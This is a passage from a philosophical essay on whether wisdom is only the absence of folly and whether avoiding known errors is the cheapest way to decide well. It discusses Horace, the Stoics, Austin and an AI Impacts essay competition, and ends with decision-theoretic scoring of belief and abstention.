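# Whether wisdom is only the absence of unwisdom, and whether avoiding known errors is the cheapest way to decide wisely

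## The question and the terms it needs

In ordinary use, wisdom is good judgement about what to do and what to value, and unwisdom, or folly, is poor judgement about the same things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wisdom in Contemporary Analytic Philosophy* (2026), philosophers in several traditions have held wisdom to be the highest epistemic good, which makes it sound like much more than the absence of folly. Yet folly is often easier to identify. If a man lends his savings to a stranger he met that morning, anyone can name the mistake, but hardly anyone could say as confidently what a wise use of the money would have been.

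Chris Leong, who works on AI systems meant to give wise advice, asks "To what extent is wisdom just the absence of unwisdom?" in *Potentially useful projects* (Leong, 2025), a list of research projects. He adds that even if being wise takes more than that, avoiding unwisdom "may still be the lowest hanging fruit". In a footnote to the Effective Altruism Forum version, Leong credits the question to Richard Kroon, a member of his research team. Kroon also suggested two other questions on the list: how to evaluate an AI system for wisdom, and which biases or mistakes make someone smart rather than wise.

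Leong's two sentences raise two claims. The *reduction claim* is that being wise is nothing more than not being unwise. The *priority claim* is that, whatever wisdom is, removing known errors is the way to improve decisions that takes the least effort. Leong commits to neither. His phrase "to what extent" allows any answer from "not at all" to "entirely", and only "entirely" is the reduction claim. Later, where he proposes tools against cognitive biases, he goes a little further and gives "a decent chance" that being wise is *primarily* about avoiding unwisdom. That claim is about how much of wisdom consists in avoidance, and it leaves open how much effort avoidance would take.

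An ordinary decision shows how the priority claim can be true while the reduction claim is false. A woman is buying a house at auction. Two mistakes often ruin such purchases: skipping the survey, and bidding more than one can afford because someone else is still bidding. She can avoid both by hiring a surveyor and writing down her limit before the auction. Suppose that nothing else she could do with the same time and money would improve her decision as much. Three houses are left, all sound and within her limit. One is near her work, one is near her increasingly frail father, and one has the garden she has always wanted. She could pick one at random without making either mistake. But she would choose more wisely if she understood what the next ten years near her father would be worth to her, and she couldn't learn that from a list of house-buying mistakes. So avoiding the two mistakes is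 the best use of her time and money, but there is more to choosing wisely than avoiding them.

The priority claim could also be false even if wisdom is only the absence of folly. Removing folly would then be the only way to become wiser, but the priority claim is about *known* errors and how little effort it takes to avoid them. A man's follies might be of kinds that nobody has yet described, or so habitual that curing them would take years, while an hour spent looking up prices would improve his next decision more. Evidence for one claim is therefore weak evidence for the other at best.

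### Horace on getting rid of folly

The idea is at least two thousand years old. Around 20 BC, the Roman poet Horace wrote a verse letter to his patron Maecenas explaining why he was giving up lyric poetry for philosophy. It contains the line *virtus est vitium fugere et sapientia prima stultitia caruisse*. In H. R. Fairclough's translation of the *Epistles*, the second half reads "to have got rid of folly is the beginning of wisdom".

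The meaning of Horace's line depends on *prima*, which can mean first in order or first in rank. Most of the sixteen English versions collected on the quotation website WIST (2011) translate it as a first step or a beginning, but two treat it as a matter of rank. Drant's version of 1567 has "wysedome chéefe of all", and the Smart and Buckley version of 1853 has "the highest wisdom". On that reading Horace comes close to the reduction claim, since the best wisdom would consist in being free of folly. On the majority's reading he is nearer to the priority claim, though saying what comes first does not establish what is cheapest.

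The surrounding argument favours the majority. Horace tells his reader that you would not refuse ointment for sore eyes just because you could never see as far as Lynceus, the sharp-sighted hero of legend. You would also want to keep off gout, even if you could never have the limbs of the athlete Glycon. "It is worth while to take some steps forward", even for people who can go no further. In the same spirit, he promises the man feverish with greed that the sayings of philosophy will rid him of much of his malady, but he does not promise a full cure. Both comparisons count against the reduction claim, because Lynceus's eyesight is more than the absence of soreness and Glycon's strength is more than the absence of gout. Horace is defending the worth of partial improvement to people who will never reach the highest level. At the end of the letter he jokes about the perfectly wise man of the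 Stoic philosophers, who is second only to Jove, a king of kings and supremely sound, unless he has a cold.

Horace also suggests that giving up a foolish desire takes less effort than pursuing it and brings a bigger prize. He describes a merchant who rushes to the furthest Indies, through sea and rocks and fire, to escape poverty, but will not sit still and learn to stop craving what he foolishly admires. Horace then asks which wrestler at the village fairs would turn down an Olympic crown if he could have it without the struggle, a "dust-free victor's palm" in A. S. Kline's translation of *The Epistles* (2005).

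The merchant also complicates any simple advice to avoid mistakes, because he spends his days working hard to avoid the wrong things. To avoid folly, a person must first judge correctly what is foolish, and that judgement already looks a lot like wisdom. Horace's answer is to trust someone wiser. Avoiding known errors is attractive for much the same reason, since someone else has already judged them to be errors.

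Elsewhere, Horace himself describes a limit to avoiding faults. In *De Arte Poetica*, his poem on the art of poetry, he imagines writing as if every reader will spot his slips, and so cautiously keeping within what they will forgive. He concludes that a poet who does this has escaped blame but not earned praise. He is talking about verse, so applying his point to wisdom needs a separate argument.

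### A definition from 2024

In 2024 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely effects of artificial intelligence, ran an essay competition on whether machines could do the work of wisdom and philosophy. Cotton-Barratt's announcement, *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, describes wisdom as something like "thinking/planning which is good at avoiding large-scale errors". The organisers presented this as a starting point and as their own approximate view, not necessarily that of AI Impacts.

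The wording resembles the reduction claim but differs in two ways. It concerns only *large-scale* errors, so a woman who loses her umbrella every week can still be wise. It also describes an ability rather than an absence, and someone who has never faced a hard choice may have made no errors yet lack that ability. The organisers also wanted thinking that helps people to take wise actions, which they left undefined ("whatever that means"), as well as to avoid unwise ones.

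Their example of something smart but not wise is a plan in which each clever step follows well from the one before, but the planner loses sight of the purpose and ends up acting against the original goal. A father might want more time with his children and take a better-paid job so that he can afford to work less later. The job is in another city, so he rents a room there for the week. The rent uses up the rise in pay, so he takes on weekend work to cover it. Each new step solves a problem that the previous one created, but he now sees his children one evening a fortnight. Someone who checks the steps one at a time will find nothing wrong, and will see the mistake only by comparing the latest step with the reason for the first. This is a promising case for the priority claim because the mistake is serious and recurrent, and checking for it takes only a minute.

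Cotton-Barratt gives another example that fits the priority claim much less well. He writes that people also need wisdom to notice that an old ontology (a way of dividing the world into kinds of thing) was "baking in some problematic assumptions". Such a mistake is not a known error until someone notices it. The organisers' definition therefore includes errors that a programme of removing known errors would miss, and some of those may be very large.

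The competition drew 90 entries, according to AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, and several entrants resisted the definition. Rudolf Laine, who took the largest prize, called the avoidance of large-scale errors "a benefit of wisdom", which makes it a result of wisdom and leaves wisdom itself undefined. Delaney (2024), in *Tentatively against making AIs ‘wise’*, objected that the definition brings to mind generals and logistics experts. Avoiding large errors is part of all effective reasoning, so it cannot distinguish wisdom from rationality. He proposed instead that wisdom is the ability to form good views about important topics by intuition. *Designing Artificial Wisdom* adds a positive definition to the organisers' one, "having good terminal goals and sub-goals", where a terminal goal is something a person wants for its own sake.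 These are objections to the reduction claim or to something near it. They do little to weaken the priority claim, because a person can hold that claim without an account of wisdom.

### Errors, outcomes and intelligence

Both claims depend on what counts as unwisdom, a word that is easily stretched to cover everything that goes badly. The historian Barbara Tuchman faced this difficulty in *The March of Folly* (1984), a study of governments that worked against their own interests. According to a review in Time, her cases include the Renaissance papacy, eighteenth-century England and the United States in the twentieth century. Stabenow (2017), in *Alternative title*, quotes the three criteria she required a policy to meet: people must have seen it as counter-productive in its own time, "not merely by hindsight"; a feasible alternative must have been available; and the policy must have belonged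 to a group and outlasted any one political lifetime. The third criterion suits her subject and can be dropped for individuals, but the first two apply well to individuals too.

Judging a decision in hindsight means separating the decision from its outcome. Staking the rent on a horse is a bad decision even if the horse wins. A homeowner who buys insurance for forty years and never has a fire has still decided well, although she would have been richer without it. David Manley, a philosopher who judged the AI Impacts competition, wrote in comments published by AI Impacts that people who take over an inherited practice without reflecting on where it came from, or whether it still applies, are often very unwise even when they get lucky. Cotton-Barratt describes unwise actions as ones that are "predictably unwise" and that people later regret. But people also regret sensible risks that happened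 to go wrong, so predictability is the better criterion.

A *known error* is therefore a recurring kind of mistake that someone has described and that people can recognise before the outcome is known. This standard is stricter than Tuchman's. A reviewer on a University of Sydney website, in *The March of Folly (1984) by Barbara Tuchman*, called her book "a glib festival of hindsight", and even a careful historian could earn that charge. Most policies have opponents. After a disaster one can usually find somebody who gave warning, while those who warned against the policies that succeeded are forgotten. So an objection made at the time is weak evidence of a known error. The evidence is stronger if the decision had features that people had already learned to associate with failure. The same reviewer complains that Tuchman never explains why governments persist in failed policies. This matters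 for the priority claim because an error can be well known and still very hard to remove.

Folly is also distinct from low intelligence. Tuchman lists incompetence as a separate kind of misgovernment. The father in the example above reasons well at every step, and Horace's merchant is energetic enough to reach India. Cotton-Barratt says the same gap could appear in machines, since at a given level of general ability, a system's capacity for wisdom "could keep up with that, or could fail to". A person of modest intelligence who knows what he doesn't understand, and asks for advice, may also commit few follies in a lifetime.

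The last distinction is between *errors of commission* and *errors of omission*. The first is doing or asserting something one should not have, like bidding past one's limit at the auction. The second is failing to do or assert something one should have, like choosing a house without considering one's father. Errors of commission are generally easier to spot because there is an act to point to. To recognise an omission, an observer has to know what the person should have done, which requires some positive idea of a good decision.

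The reduction claim depends heavily on which omissions count as unwise. If none do, a person can avoid unwisdom by doing nothing. If every failure to choose as well as possible counts, then the absence of unwisdom is the same thing as choosing as well as possible, and the reduction claim is true by definition. Tuchman's criteria suggest a usable middle position, in which an omission is unwise when a better course was open to the person and he had reason at the time to see it.

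## Whether not being unwise is the same as being wise

### Two kinds of opposite

The reduction claim treats being wise and being not unwise as the same thing. Whether they are depends on what kind of opposites "wise" and "unwise" are. *The Singular Square*, by the linguist Laurence Horn, describes two kinds, a distinction that goes back to Aristotle. *Contradictories* are opposites of which exactly one must apply, so a whole number that isn't odd must be even. *Contraries* can't both apply, but both can fail to. A shirt can't be both black all over and white all over, but a blue shirt is neither, so learning that a shirt isn't black all over doesn't establish that it is white.

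Both sides accept that a wise person is not unwise, because nobody is wise and unwise in the same respect. The claim that wisdom is only the absence of unwisdom also requires the converse, that anyone who is not unwise is wise. This means that everyone is either wise or unwise, so a single person who is neither would refute the claim.

A stone is neither wise nor unwise, so not being unwise isn't always the same as being wise. Horn explains many words beginning with "un-" by what Aristotle called *privation*, the absence of a property from something that one would expect to have it at the time. Nobody calls a stone blind, because nobody expects it to see. Likewise, nobody expects wisdom of a stone, or of an infant yet. Someone who thinks wisdom is only the absence of unwisdom can therefore restrict the claim to people old enough to run their own lives, without losing anything important.

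An ordinary sensible adult is a harder case. A bus driver of fifty has paid off his flat, keeps his promises and sees the dentist twice a year. He has never done anything his friends would call stupid. But a friend wondering whether to leave her husband doesn't think of asking him, and if she did, he would say it was up to her. Few people would call him either wise or unwise. Otto Jespersen, a grammarian whom Horn quotes, noticed in 1917 that "unwise means more than not wise and approaches foolish". If so, a person can be neither wise nor unwise, like the bus driver.

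Horn's test seems to support this, but it is limited evidence. "She was happy, or at least not unhappy" sounds natural, and the reverse order sounds wrong, because "or at least" introduces a weaker claim. "It was a wise decision, or at least not an unwise one" sounds just as natural. But so does another of Horn's examples, "possible, or at least not impossible", although nothing can be neither possible nor impossible. People evidently hear a gap even where none is logically possible. The bus driver is better evidence of a gap, because we can describe him and there are many people like him.

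Ordinary conversation tends to blur the difference between "not wise" and "unwise". When a colleague says that it "wasn't wise" to email the whole department, she means that it was foolish. Horn puts this down to politeness. People avoid criticising directly, so listeners take the denial of a compliment as a criticism. They are much slower to take the denial of a criticism as a compliment, and someone who hears that Pierre isn't nasty does not conclude that he is nice. There are exceptions, such as "no fool", which Horn quotes from George Puttenham, writing in 1589, as an understatement for a very wise man. But an understatement works only if the listener realises that the speaker means more than the words literally mean.

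### The Stoic reply

The Stoics would have called the bus driver a fool. Diogenes Laertius, an ancient biographer of the philosophers, reports in *Vitae philosophorum* that they recognised nothing between virtue and vice, just as a stick must be either straight or crooked. Aristotle's followers, the Peripatetics, placed the state of a person who is improving between the two. The Stoics equated wisdom with virtue, so they recognised nothing between wisdom and folly either. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they held that anyone who is not virtuous and wise is totally bad and foolish, however much progress he has made. They compared him to a drowning man, who drowns whether he is yards or inches below the surface.

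If the Stoics are right, "W or U" is true of every adult. The stick also fits the reduction claim unusually well, because a stick needs only to be free of bends to be straight. Height is different, because a man who isn't short may still not be tall. The reduction claim therefore depends largely on whether "wise" is like "straight", which names the limit reached when every defect has gone, or like "tall", which names the upper part of a scale. The comparison with the stick illustrates the first view but gives no reason to accept it, and a Peripatetic could reply with a comparison to tall men. Horn finds the same pattern in political slogans such as "either you are with us or you are with the terrorists". The reasoning holds if there are only two sides, but a person who is on neither has no reason to grant that.

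Ordinary usage favours the Peripatetics. People say that one friend is a little wiser than another, and they call a grandmother wise while remembering some terrible decisions she made about money. The Stoics could answer that ordinary usage is lax. Even so, their view is a poor basis for the reduction claim, which requires us to understand folly before wisdom. The 2026 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry quotes A. A. Long's description of the Stoic sage, who "knows infallibly what should be done in each situation of life". By that standard, being free of folly means being infallible about what to do. Folly then includes everything short of perfect wisdom, and nobody could say what the sage is free from without first saying what he knows. One Stoic argument reported in *Vitae philosophorum* also starts from virtue, concluding that vice exists because it is the opposite of virtue.

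The Stoic view is also hard to combine with the priority claim. On this view, foolishness has no degrees, so a man who has rid himself of nine follies out of ten is still as much a fool as before. If that is right, there is little to gain from removing errors one at a time.

### Austin and the words whose negative comes first

J. L. Austin, an Oxford philosopher who studied ordinary language, offers a better way to treat folly as the more basic idea. In his lecture *A Plea for Excuses* (1956), he warned against assuming that the positive word in a pair must be the more basic one. Often the negative-looking word marks something abnormal, and the positive word, if it exists at all, only rules the abnormality out. His example is "inadvertently". A man walking down a public path crushes a snail inadvertently if he doesn't watch his feet closely enough to miss it. English speakers have no use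 for "advertently". We can say that he did *not* do it inadvertently, but acts not done inadvertently have nothing else in common.

If "wise" were a word of this kind, the reduction claim would be true and interesting. Calling a decision wise would only deny that it was foolish, and anyone looking for a nature that all wise decisions share would be misunderstanding how the word works.

In everyday talk, "wise" often seems to mean only "not unwise". "You'd be wise to take a coat" means that it would be foolish not to. Someone who says "It would be wise to get that in writing" is warning against a particular mistake, without implying that a person who avoids it has any deep understanding.

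The idea that "wise" only rules out folly doesn't carry over to wise people or to decisions we admire. Austin points out that no adverb fits when someone does a thing in the standard way. A man who sits down in his chair as usual does so neither intentionally nor unintentionally. In the same way, a woman buttering her toast does it neither wisely nor foolishly. If "wisely" only ruled out folly, she would be buttering it wisely. Like "foolishly", "wisely" applies only when something is out of the ordinary, and in its case that something must be unusually good.

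The way English forms these words also suggests that people learn to recognise both wisdom and foolishness. Jespersen noted that English speakers add "un-" to favourable adjectives such as "worthy" but not to "wicked" or "foolish". So English has "unwise" but not "unfoolish", and it has a separate word, "foolish", for the bad end of the scale. This evidence is weak, because Austin is surely right that we should assume nothing about opposites from how the words look.

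### The dilemma over omissions

A defender of the reduction claim can always count more things as unwise until everyone is either wise or unwise. The bus driver could have asked his friend how she was, learned Italian, or noticed ten years ago that he was lonely. If failing to do these things was unwise, then he is unwise and no longer a counterexample.

The AI Impacts entry that defined wisdom as having good goals lists the large-scale errors that a person can make in choosing an ultimate goal. The goal may leave out something she really wanted or include something she really didn't. It may be unachievable, or too risky to pursue. It may strike a bad balance between different kinds of value, harm other people, or have an unforeseen dystopian feature. It may also be fairly good but far from the best available, and so miss out on massive value. The entry concludes that someone who avoids all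 of these errors will have a good goal.

She certainly will, because the same entry also lists the merits of a good goal, and most of the errors are just failures to have those merits. For example, a good goal includes everything she wants, and the matching error is forgetting something she wants. A good goal also takes account of what she gives up by pursuing it, and the matching error is missing massive value because she didn't consider this. Any kind of excellence can be described this way. A great novel is one that avoids every error, if we count both having flat characters and failing to be as good as *Middlemarch* as errors. The reduction claim is then true, but someone who didn't already know what a good goal or a great novel was would learn nothing from it.

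Suppose instead that missing a good never counts as an error. Then consider a man who lives on a small pension in a rented room, eats sensibly and pays his rent. He turns down every invitation because evenings out sometimes go badly, and he has no opinions that could turn out to be false. He has wronged nobody and regrets nothing. On this version of the claim he is wise, and wiser than a woman who raised four children, ran a school and made a dozen bad mistakes on the way. That can't be right, and even the Stoics would not have accepted it, because they said that practical wisdom concerns what to do as well as what to abstain from.

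Tuchman's criteria suggest a middle position, on which an omission is unwise only if the person had reason at the time to see a better course. This version is informative because it doesn't count every shortfall as folly. It still counts the man in the rented room as unwise, since he has had reason for years to see that he was missing something.

There is a middle ground between being unwise and being wise. Suppose two women each have an elderly mother who can no longer manage the stairs. The first carefully and kindly compares a care home with a stairlift, and picks the stairlift. The second thinks about what her mother does all day, realises that she goes upstairs only to look at the street, and moves the bed down to the front room. The first woman did nothing foolish. She had no particular reason to think of moving the bed, so she wasn't at fault for missing it, but the second woman was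 still wiser. The 2026 Stanford entry describes this difference when it says that wise people can imagine "alternative ideas, points of view, and solutions that the unwise often miss".

A defender could say that the first woman did have reason to see it, since the facts were in front of her. But that defines what she had reason to see as whatever a wiser person would have seen, so the list of follies again comes from an account of wisdom. Only the second of the three ways to treat omissions gives a reduction claim worth discussing, and on that reading the claim is false.

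### What is left when only freedom from error remains

We can ask the same question about the accounts of wisdom that philosophers have defended. If we remove every requirement from an account except freedom from error, does what remains still describe a wise person?

Socrates looks like the best case for the reduction claim. In Plato's *Apology*, the oracle at Delphi declares that nobody is wiser than he is. Puzzled, he questions politicians, poets and craftsmen who have a reputation for wisdom, and finds that they claim knowledge they don't have. The craftsmen do know their crafts, but they also claim to know about much else. Socrates doesn't make this mistake, and at first sight that is all his wisdom amounts to.

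The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's older entry, *Wisdom*, tries to draw a definition of wisdom from the story about Socrates. The simplest attempt says that a person is wise if and only if she believes she isn't. This fails because many people correctly believe that they aren't wise. A second attempt says that the wise believe they know nothing. Socrates wouldn't have accepted this, since he granted that the craftsmen knew their crafts. The 2026 entry considers a milder version, on which people are wise to the extent that they don't believe they know the answers to the most important and perplexing philosophical questions. That version would rate a first-year student highly for admitting that she has no idea what justice is.

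The most careful attempt is what the older entry calls an accuracy theory. On this theory, a person is wise if and only if, for every proposition *p*, she believes that she knows *p* exactly when she does know *p*. The theory puts no condition on what she knows. The entry's counterexample is someone who knows very little, none of it important, and is so cautious that she never claims to know more. She meets the theory's condition, but nobody would go to her for information or advice, and she isn't wise.

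This is the clearest counterexample in the literature on wisdom to the claim that wisdom is only the absence of unwisdom, because the theory it refutes requires nothing except freedom from a certain kind of error. A forecaster who never makes a forecast is in a similar position, and formal methods can measure what he loses by not forecasting.

The accuracy theory also excludes people it should include. A wise woman may have excellent grounds for thinking that she knows something that others show to be false five hundred years after her death. This is not a problem for the reduction claim, because unwisdom is poor judgement and being misled by good evidence is bad luck. The philosopher Sharon Ryan makes a similar allowance. According to the 2026 entry, she requires justified beliefs rather than knowledge, because knowledge requires truth and that requirement would exclude Socrates, Confucius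 and Hypatia from the wise. One of her conditions is that a wise person has very few *unjustified* beliefs.

That condition concerns only error, and it seems right as far as it goes. The older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry includes it as one of four conditions for wisdom, along with extensive factual and theoretical knowledge, knowing how to live well, and succeeding at living well. Without the other three, the cautious woman who knows almost nothing would again count as wise.

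Shane Ryan, another philosopher, has a stricter version that deals with part of the problem. On his version, a wise person believes what is appropriate for her to believe in all but a few cases, which includes suspending judgement when she should. A woman who won't believe her brother drinks, despite the bottles in front of her, fails this condition even if she holds no unjustified belief instead. But what is appropriate to believe depends on one's evidence, and a sheltered boy of nineteen can respond perfectly to the little he has seen. Aristotle and, more recently, Rosalind Hursthouse thought practical wisdom takes a good deal of experience of life, which this boy lacks even though he has made no mistakes that more experience would correct.

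Robert Nozick's account looks more promising for the reduction claim because he gives danger a prominent place. He says wisdom is what one needs to understand in order to live well, cope with the central problems and avoid the dangers of human life. He lists about fifteen things a wise person knows. Two of them are which dangers threaten her goals and how to recognise and avoid them. A few more concern limits, such as what isn't feasible to achieve. The rest include the most important goals and values of life, the true and unapparent value of various things, and how to cope with "the major good things too".

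Suppose that only the two items about dangers remain. Nozick describes them as dangers to "the achieving of these goals", but the goals have been removed. Nobody could list the dangers a person needs to recognise without some idea of what that person is trying to do. An easy life with plenty of distractions is a danger to a monk, while an avalanche is a danger to a mountaineer. So the part of Nozick's account that sounds most like avoiding folly depends on the part about goals.

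Stephen Grimm holds that a wise person must know what is good or important for well-being, where she stands in relation to it, and a strategy for obtaining it. If wisdom were only freedom from error, she would just need to have no false beliefs on these three subjects. Someone who had never thought about them would meet that requirement, but he would lack the knowledge that Grimm says wisdom requires.

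A decent reply on behalf of the reduction claim is that real people already have views about what matters. A man of forty has them even if he has never thought about it, because he spends his evenings on something. If he loses his false views, perhaps the true ones will remain. This works when he has few alternatives and already knows them all. If he must either sell the shop or keep it, and keeping it would be folly, he knows to sell it. Most questions that people bring to the wise aren't like this. A girl choosing a career can rule out ten that would make her miserable and still have several hundred left. Even when the list of options is short, someone has to draw it up, and the woman who moved the bed downstairs was wise because she added an option.

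Several philosophers test their accounts of wisdom against the wise person's role as an adviser in difficult situations. The 2026 entry uses this role to argue that the wise need more than the correct theory of well-being, since an adviser who could say only what is ultimately valuable could not suggest any concrete steps. The role also counts against the reduction claim. An adviser who knew every common folly and nothing else could tell a widow not to sell the house in the first year and not to lend money to her nephew. This is excellent advice, and many widows would have been better off with it. But he could not tell her how to spend her days now.

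Dennis Whitcomb, another of the philosophers in the entry, describes a deeply depressed man who has no ambition except to stay in his room, but who knows a great deal, including how to live well. Whitcomb says that he would take this man's advice to heart and think him wise. Others reply that someone who knew how to live well but truly didn't care to try would be too irrational to count as wise. The depressed man and the pensioner in the rented room both stay indoors and miss most of what is good in life, so neither has the better record. If Whitcomb is even partly right, and the depressed man is the wiser of the two, the difference must lie in what he knows.

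### Whether spotting folly already takes wisdom

Horace's merchant raised the worry that judging what is foolish already takes something like wisdom. That worry can also serve as an objection to the reduction claim, because if a person needs wisdom before he can get rid of his folly, wisdom can't just be what is left when the folly is gone.

The conclusion doesn't follow. Finding some tumours takes a radiologist, but a person can be free of tumours without knowing any radiology, and the need for radiologists doesn't show that health is more than the absence of disease. The argument is about how people get rid of folly, and it matters most for those who have no one wiser to ask.

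Some kinds of folly are hard to see without something close to wisdom. Austin describes a commander who has excellent intelligence and excellent principles ("the five golden rules for winning victories") and still adopts a plan that leads to disaster. He has failed to *appreciate the situation*, which means putting what he knows into a form that his principles can be applied to. Austin thought that this happens in civilian life too, and that it explains much thoughtlessness and lack of imagination. For example, a manager who knows that one of her staff lost his wife in March, and that one shouldn't burden the bereaved, might quietly take him off all his projects, which were the only thing getting him out of the house. Checking her facts and her principle wouldn't reveal the mistake, because both are correct. To notice it, one has to see the man's position as he does. Austin suggests that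 reading E. M. Forster might help with this, even if it made us no more knowledgeable or clever.

Other errors are even harder to identify, because whether they are errors depends on unsettled philosophical questions. Suppose that a foundation can either save a hundred lives for certain or fund a project with a one-in-a-billion chance of saving a trillion. The project saves a thousand lives on average. Some theories of rational choice imply that the foundation should fund it, and that refusing would throw away nine hundred lives. Others imply that staking everything on so small a chance is fanatical, and that a hundred people would almost certainly die for nothing. Either choice is therefore a terrible mistake under some theory. The one-in-a-billion estimate is also open to dispute, since it depends on what counts as a reasonable starting belief about something that has never happened.

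Experience doesn't settle such questions. Judging whether a method of deciding has worked well requires a standard of success, and people disagree about the standard. Matt Stichter, who thinks of virtues as skills, has a related worry about morality, that people need feedback to develop skills and it is hard to tell whether one is getting morality right. Some AI safety researchers worry about this because AI systems could one day make irreversible choices based on an answer to these questions, and being highly capable in subjects where someone can check the results would not guarantee good judgement on these questions.

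Most folly isn't like this, though. A man who bids past the limit he wrote down an hour earlier is making a mistake by his own standards, and his wife can see that without having a view on what makes a life good. People with different standards also often condemn the same act. A hedonist thinks only pleasure matters in the end, and a Stoic thinks only virtue does, but both would tell a friend not to marry someone for a bet. According to the 2026 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, it is unrealistic and unnecessary to expect even wise people to have a worked-out theory of well-being. It would be odd to demand one of someone who only wants to stop being foolish.

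People can also learn many of their errors from experience, without a theory of wisdom. Austin remarks in passing that he doesn't know how many of his listeners keep "a list of the kinds of fool" they make of themselves. Keeping such a list requires honesty and a decent memory. If a person records four times that he agreed to something while tired and regretted it by morning, he has found a known error. Someone else can then follow the rule "never agree to anything after ten at night" without understanding the reason for it. Austin also doubted that our various ideals need to fit together into a single "Good Life for Man". If he was right, a complete positive account of wisdom may be impossible, but people can still keep lists of their follies.

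So the objection holds only for some errors. People can recognise many follies with ordinary sense, but they need less common judgement to recognise other errors, such as misreading another person's position or pursuing the wrong goal altogether. This is a problem for the reduction claim, because a person could avoid all the easily recognised follies and still be well short of wise. It is much less of a problem for the priority claim, which concerns only errors that someone has already described.

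### The version that survives

The reduction claim as it stands is false on any reading that makes it informative. The bus driver, the cautious woman who knows very little and the first of the two daughters are all free of folly without being wise. But none of them has had to avoid very much, which suggests a better version of the claim. The cautious woman avoids error by claiming almost nothing, and the bus driver has had a quiet life.

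Suppose instead that a person *reliably* avoids serious folly through a long life with hard decisions in it, by her own judgement and not by luck or by following someone else's rules. Suppose too that folly includes passing up great goods that she had reason to see. It is difficult to imagine her doing this without knowing much of what is on Nozick's list. She would need to understand her own motives and know what other people are like and when to stop. Jason Swartwood, who doubts that psychologists' scales measure wisdom in the philosophers' sense, compares practical wisdom to the expertise of a firefighter. A record without serious mistakes is strong evidence of that expertise in someone who has fought fires for thirty years, but no evidence of it in someone who has never been to one.

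The defensible version of the reduction claim is therefore that *the ability to reliably avoid serious folly, in a life that offers plenty of opportunities for it, is most of what makes a person wise*. This is close to the AI Impacts competition organisers' starting definition, and to Leong's suggestion that wisdom may be primarily a matter of avoiding unwisdom. "Most" is a judgement, and the arguments here don't establish the proportion. If the bus driver had come through a divorce, a bankrupt employer and a daughter's long illness without doing anything seriously foolish, his friends would probably have started to ask him for advice, though he might still have little to say to the friend who had to choose between two good lives.

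## What avoiding errors guarantees in belief and in choice

Someone who claims to know almost nothing makes very few mistakes but misses most of what she could have known. In the title essay of *The Will to Believe, and Other Essays in Popular Philosophy*, William James wrote that anyone who wants knowledge must know the truth and must avoid error, and he called these "two separable laws". A man who believes every email he receives follows the first law perfectly, because he believes all the true ones, but he also falls for the frauds. If he believed none of his emails, he would avoid every fraud but miss the truth in the rest.

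James was answering the mathematician W. K. Clifford, who had argued in 1877 that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. To James this sounded like a general telling his soldiers to stay out of battle forever so that nobody gets wounded. He also denied that caution is automatically wiser. In a passage about religious belief, reprinted in Broadview Press' *The True and the Useful* (2011), he says that the sceptic gives in to a fear of error and the believer to a hope of truth. He then asks of that fear, "by what, forsooth, is the supreme wisdom of this passion warranted?" Anyone who equates wisdom with avoiding mistakes needs to answer that question. A sensible answer would depend on how bad the error would be and how valuable the truth would be, and we can put numbers on both.

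### When silence pays

Suppose that a woman gets 1 point for a right answer, loses *k* points for a wrong one, and gets nothing if she abstains. If *p* is the probability that she is right, answering earns her on average

*p* − *k*(1 − *p*) = (1 + *k*)*p* − *k*.

Abstaining earns 0, so answering pays only when *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*).

If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one earns, *k* is 1 and the threshold is 0.5. If it loses nine times as many, the threshold is 0.9. Someone who is 80% sure should therefore answer in the first case, where she gains 0.6 of a point on average, and stay silent in the second, where answering would lose her one point on average. At *k* = 99 she needs to be more than 99% sure. As *k* grows without limit, the threshold approaches certainty, and the best policy is to stay silent about anything she could be wrong about.

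The same formula shows how much a forecaster loses by staying silent. If he is 95% sure of each of a hundred forecasts and publishes none of them, his expected loss is 90 points at *k* = 1. At *k* = 9, which penalizes mistakes severely, he still loses half a point per forecast, or 50 points in total, even though his record contains no errors.

His silence seems to lose him nothing only if right answers earn nothing. Answering then carries risk without reward, so nobody can do better than staying silent. That scoring rule matches the version of the reduction claim on which missing a good never counts as unwise. If we instead deduct *m* points for silence, the threshold for answering falls to (*k* − *m*)/(1 + *k*). At *k* = 9, deducting 4 points lowers it from 0.9 to 0.5. Deducting 9 lowers it to zero, and people should then answer every question, including those they know nothing about.

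The formula doesn't determine what *k* and *m* should be. In a pub quiz, a wrong answer does very little harm. When a stranger asks whether the mushroom in her basket is safe to eat, a wrong answer may kill her, while "I don't know" means she misses a supper. Using the same *k* for both is a serious mistake, and recognizing that requires knowing what matters in each case.

### What caution does to a set of beliefs

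The philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2015) worked out James's two aims more fully in *Jamesian epistemology formalised*. He considers a person who can believe a claim, disbelieve it or suspend judgement. She gains *R* if she is right and loses *W* if she is wrong. When *W* is larger than *R*, she should believe a claim only if its probability is at least *W*/(*R* + *W*), which is the threshold above with *k* equal to *W*/*R*. With *R* = 1 and *W* = 2, for example, she should believe that God exists only if she thinks it at least two-thirds likely.

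Pettigrew also asks what follows if we rule out only *dominated* sets of beliefs. One option dominates another if it does at least as well in every case and better in at least one. Consider someone who believes both that it will rain tomorrow and that it won't. She is certain to be right once and wrong once. If being right earns 3 points and being wrong loses 1, she finishes with 2 whatever the weather, so her contradiction beats suspending judgement on both claims, which scores 0. If being right earns 1 and being wrong loses 3, she finishes with −2, and suspending judgement dominates. In this example, then, she has a reason to be consistent only if she minds error more than she values truth. This supports avoiding error, but even then she could believe only that it will rain, believe only that it won't, or suspend judgement, and the test gives her no way to choose among them.

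But more caution doesn't always mean more consistency. In another of Pettigrew's examples, a person has nine possibilities and no evidence favouring any of them. Suppose that a ring is in one of nine boxes, and that for each box she can believe that it holds the ring, deny it or suspend judgement. She earns 1 point each time she is right and loses 3 each time she is wrong. If she denies it for all nine boxes, she is right eight times and wrong once, which gives her 5 points for certain. If she denies it for eight and suspends judgement on the ninth, she gets 8 points if the ring is in the ninth box and 4 if it isn't. If she denies it for eight and believes it for the ninth, she gets 9 points if the ring is in the ninth box and 1 if it isn't.

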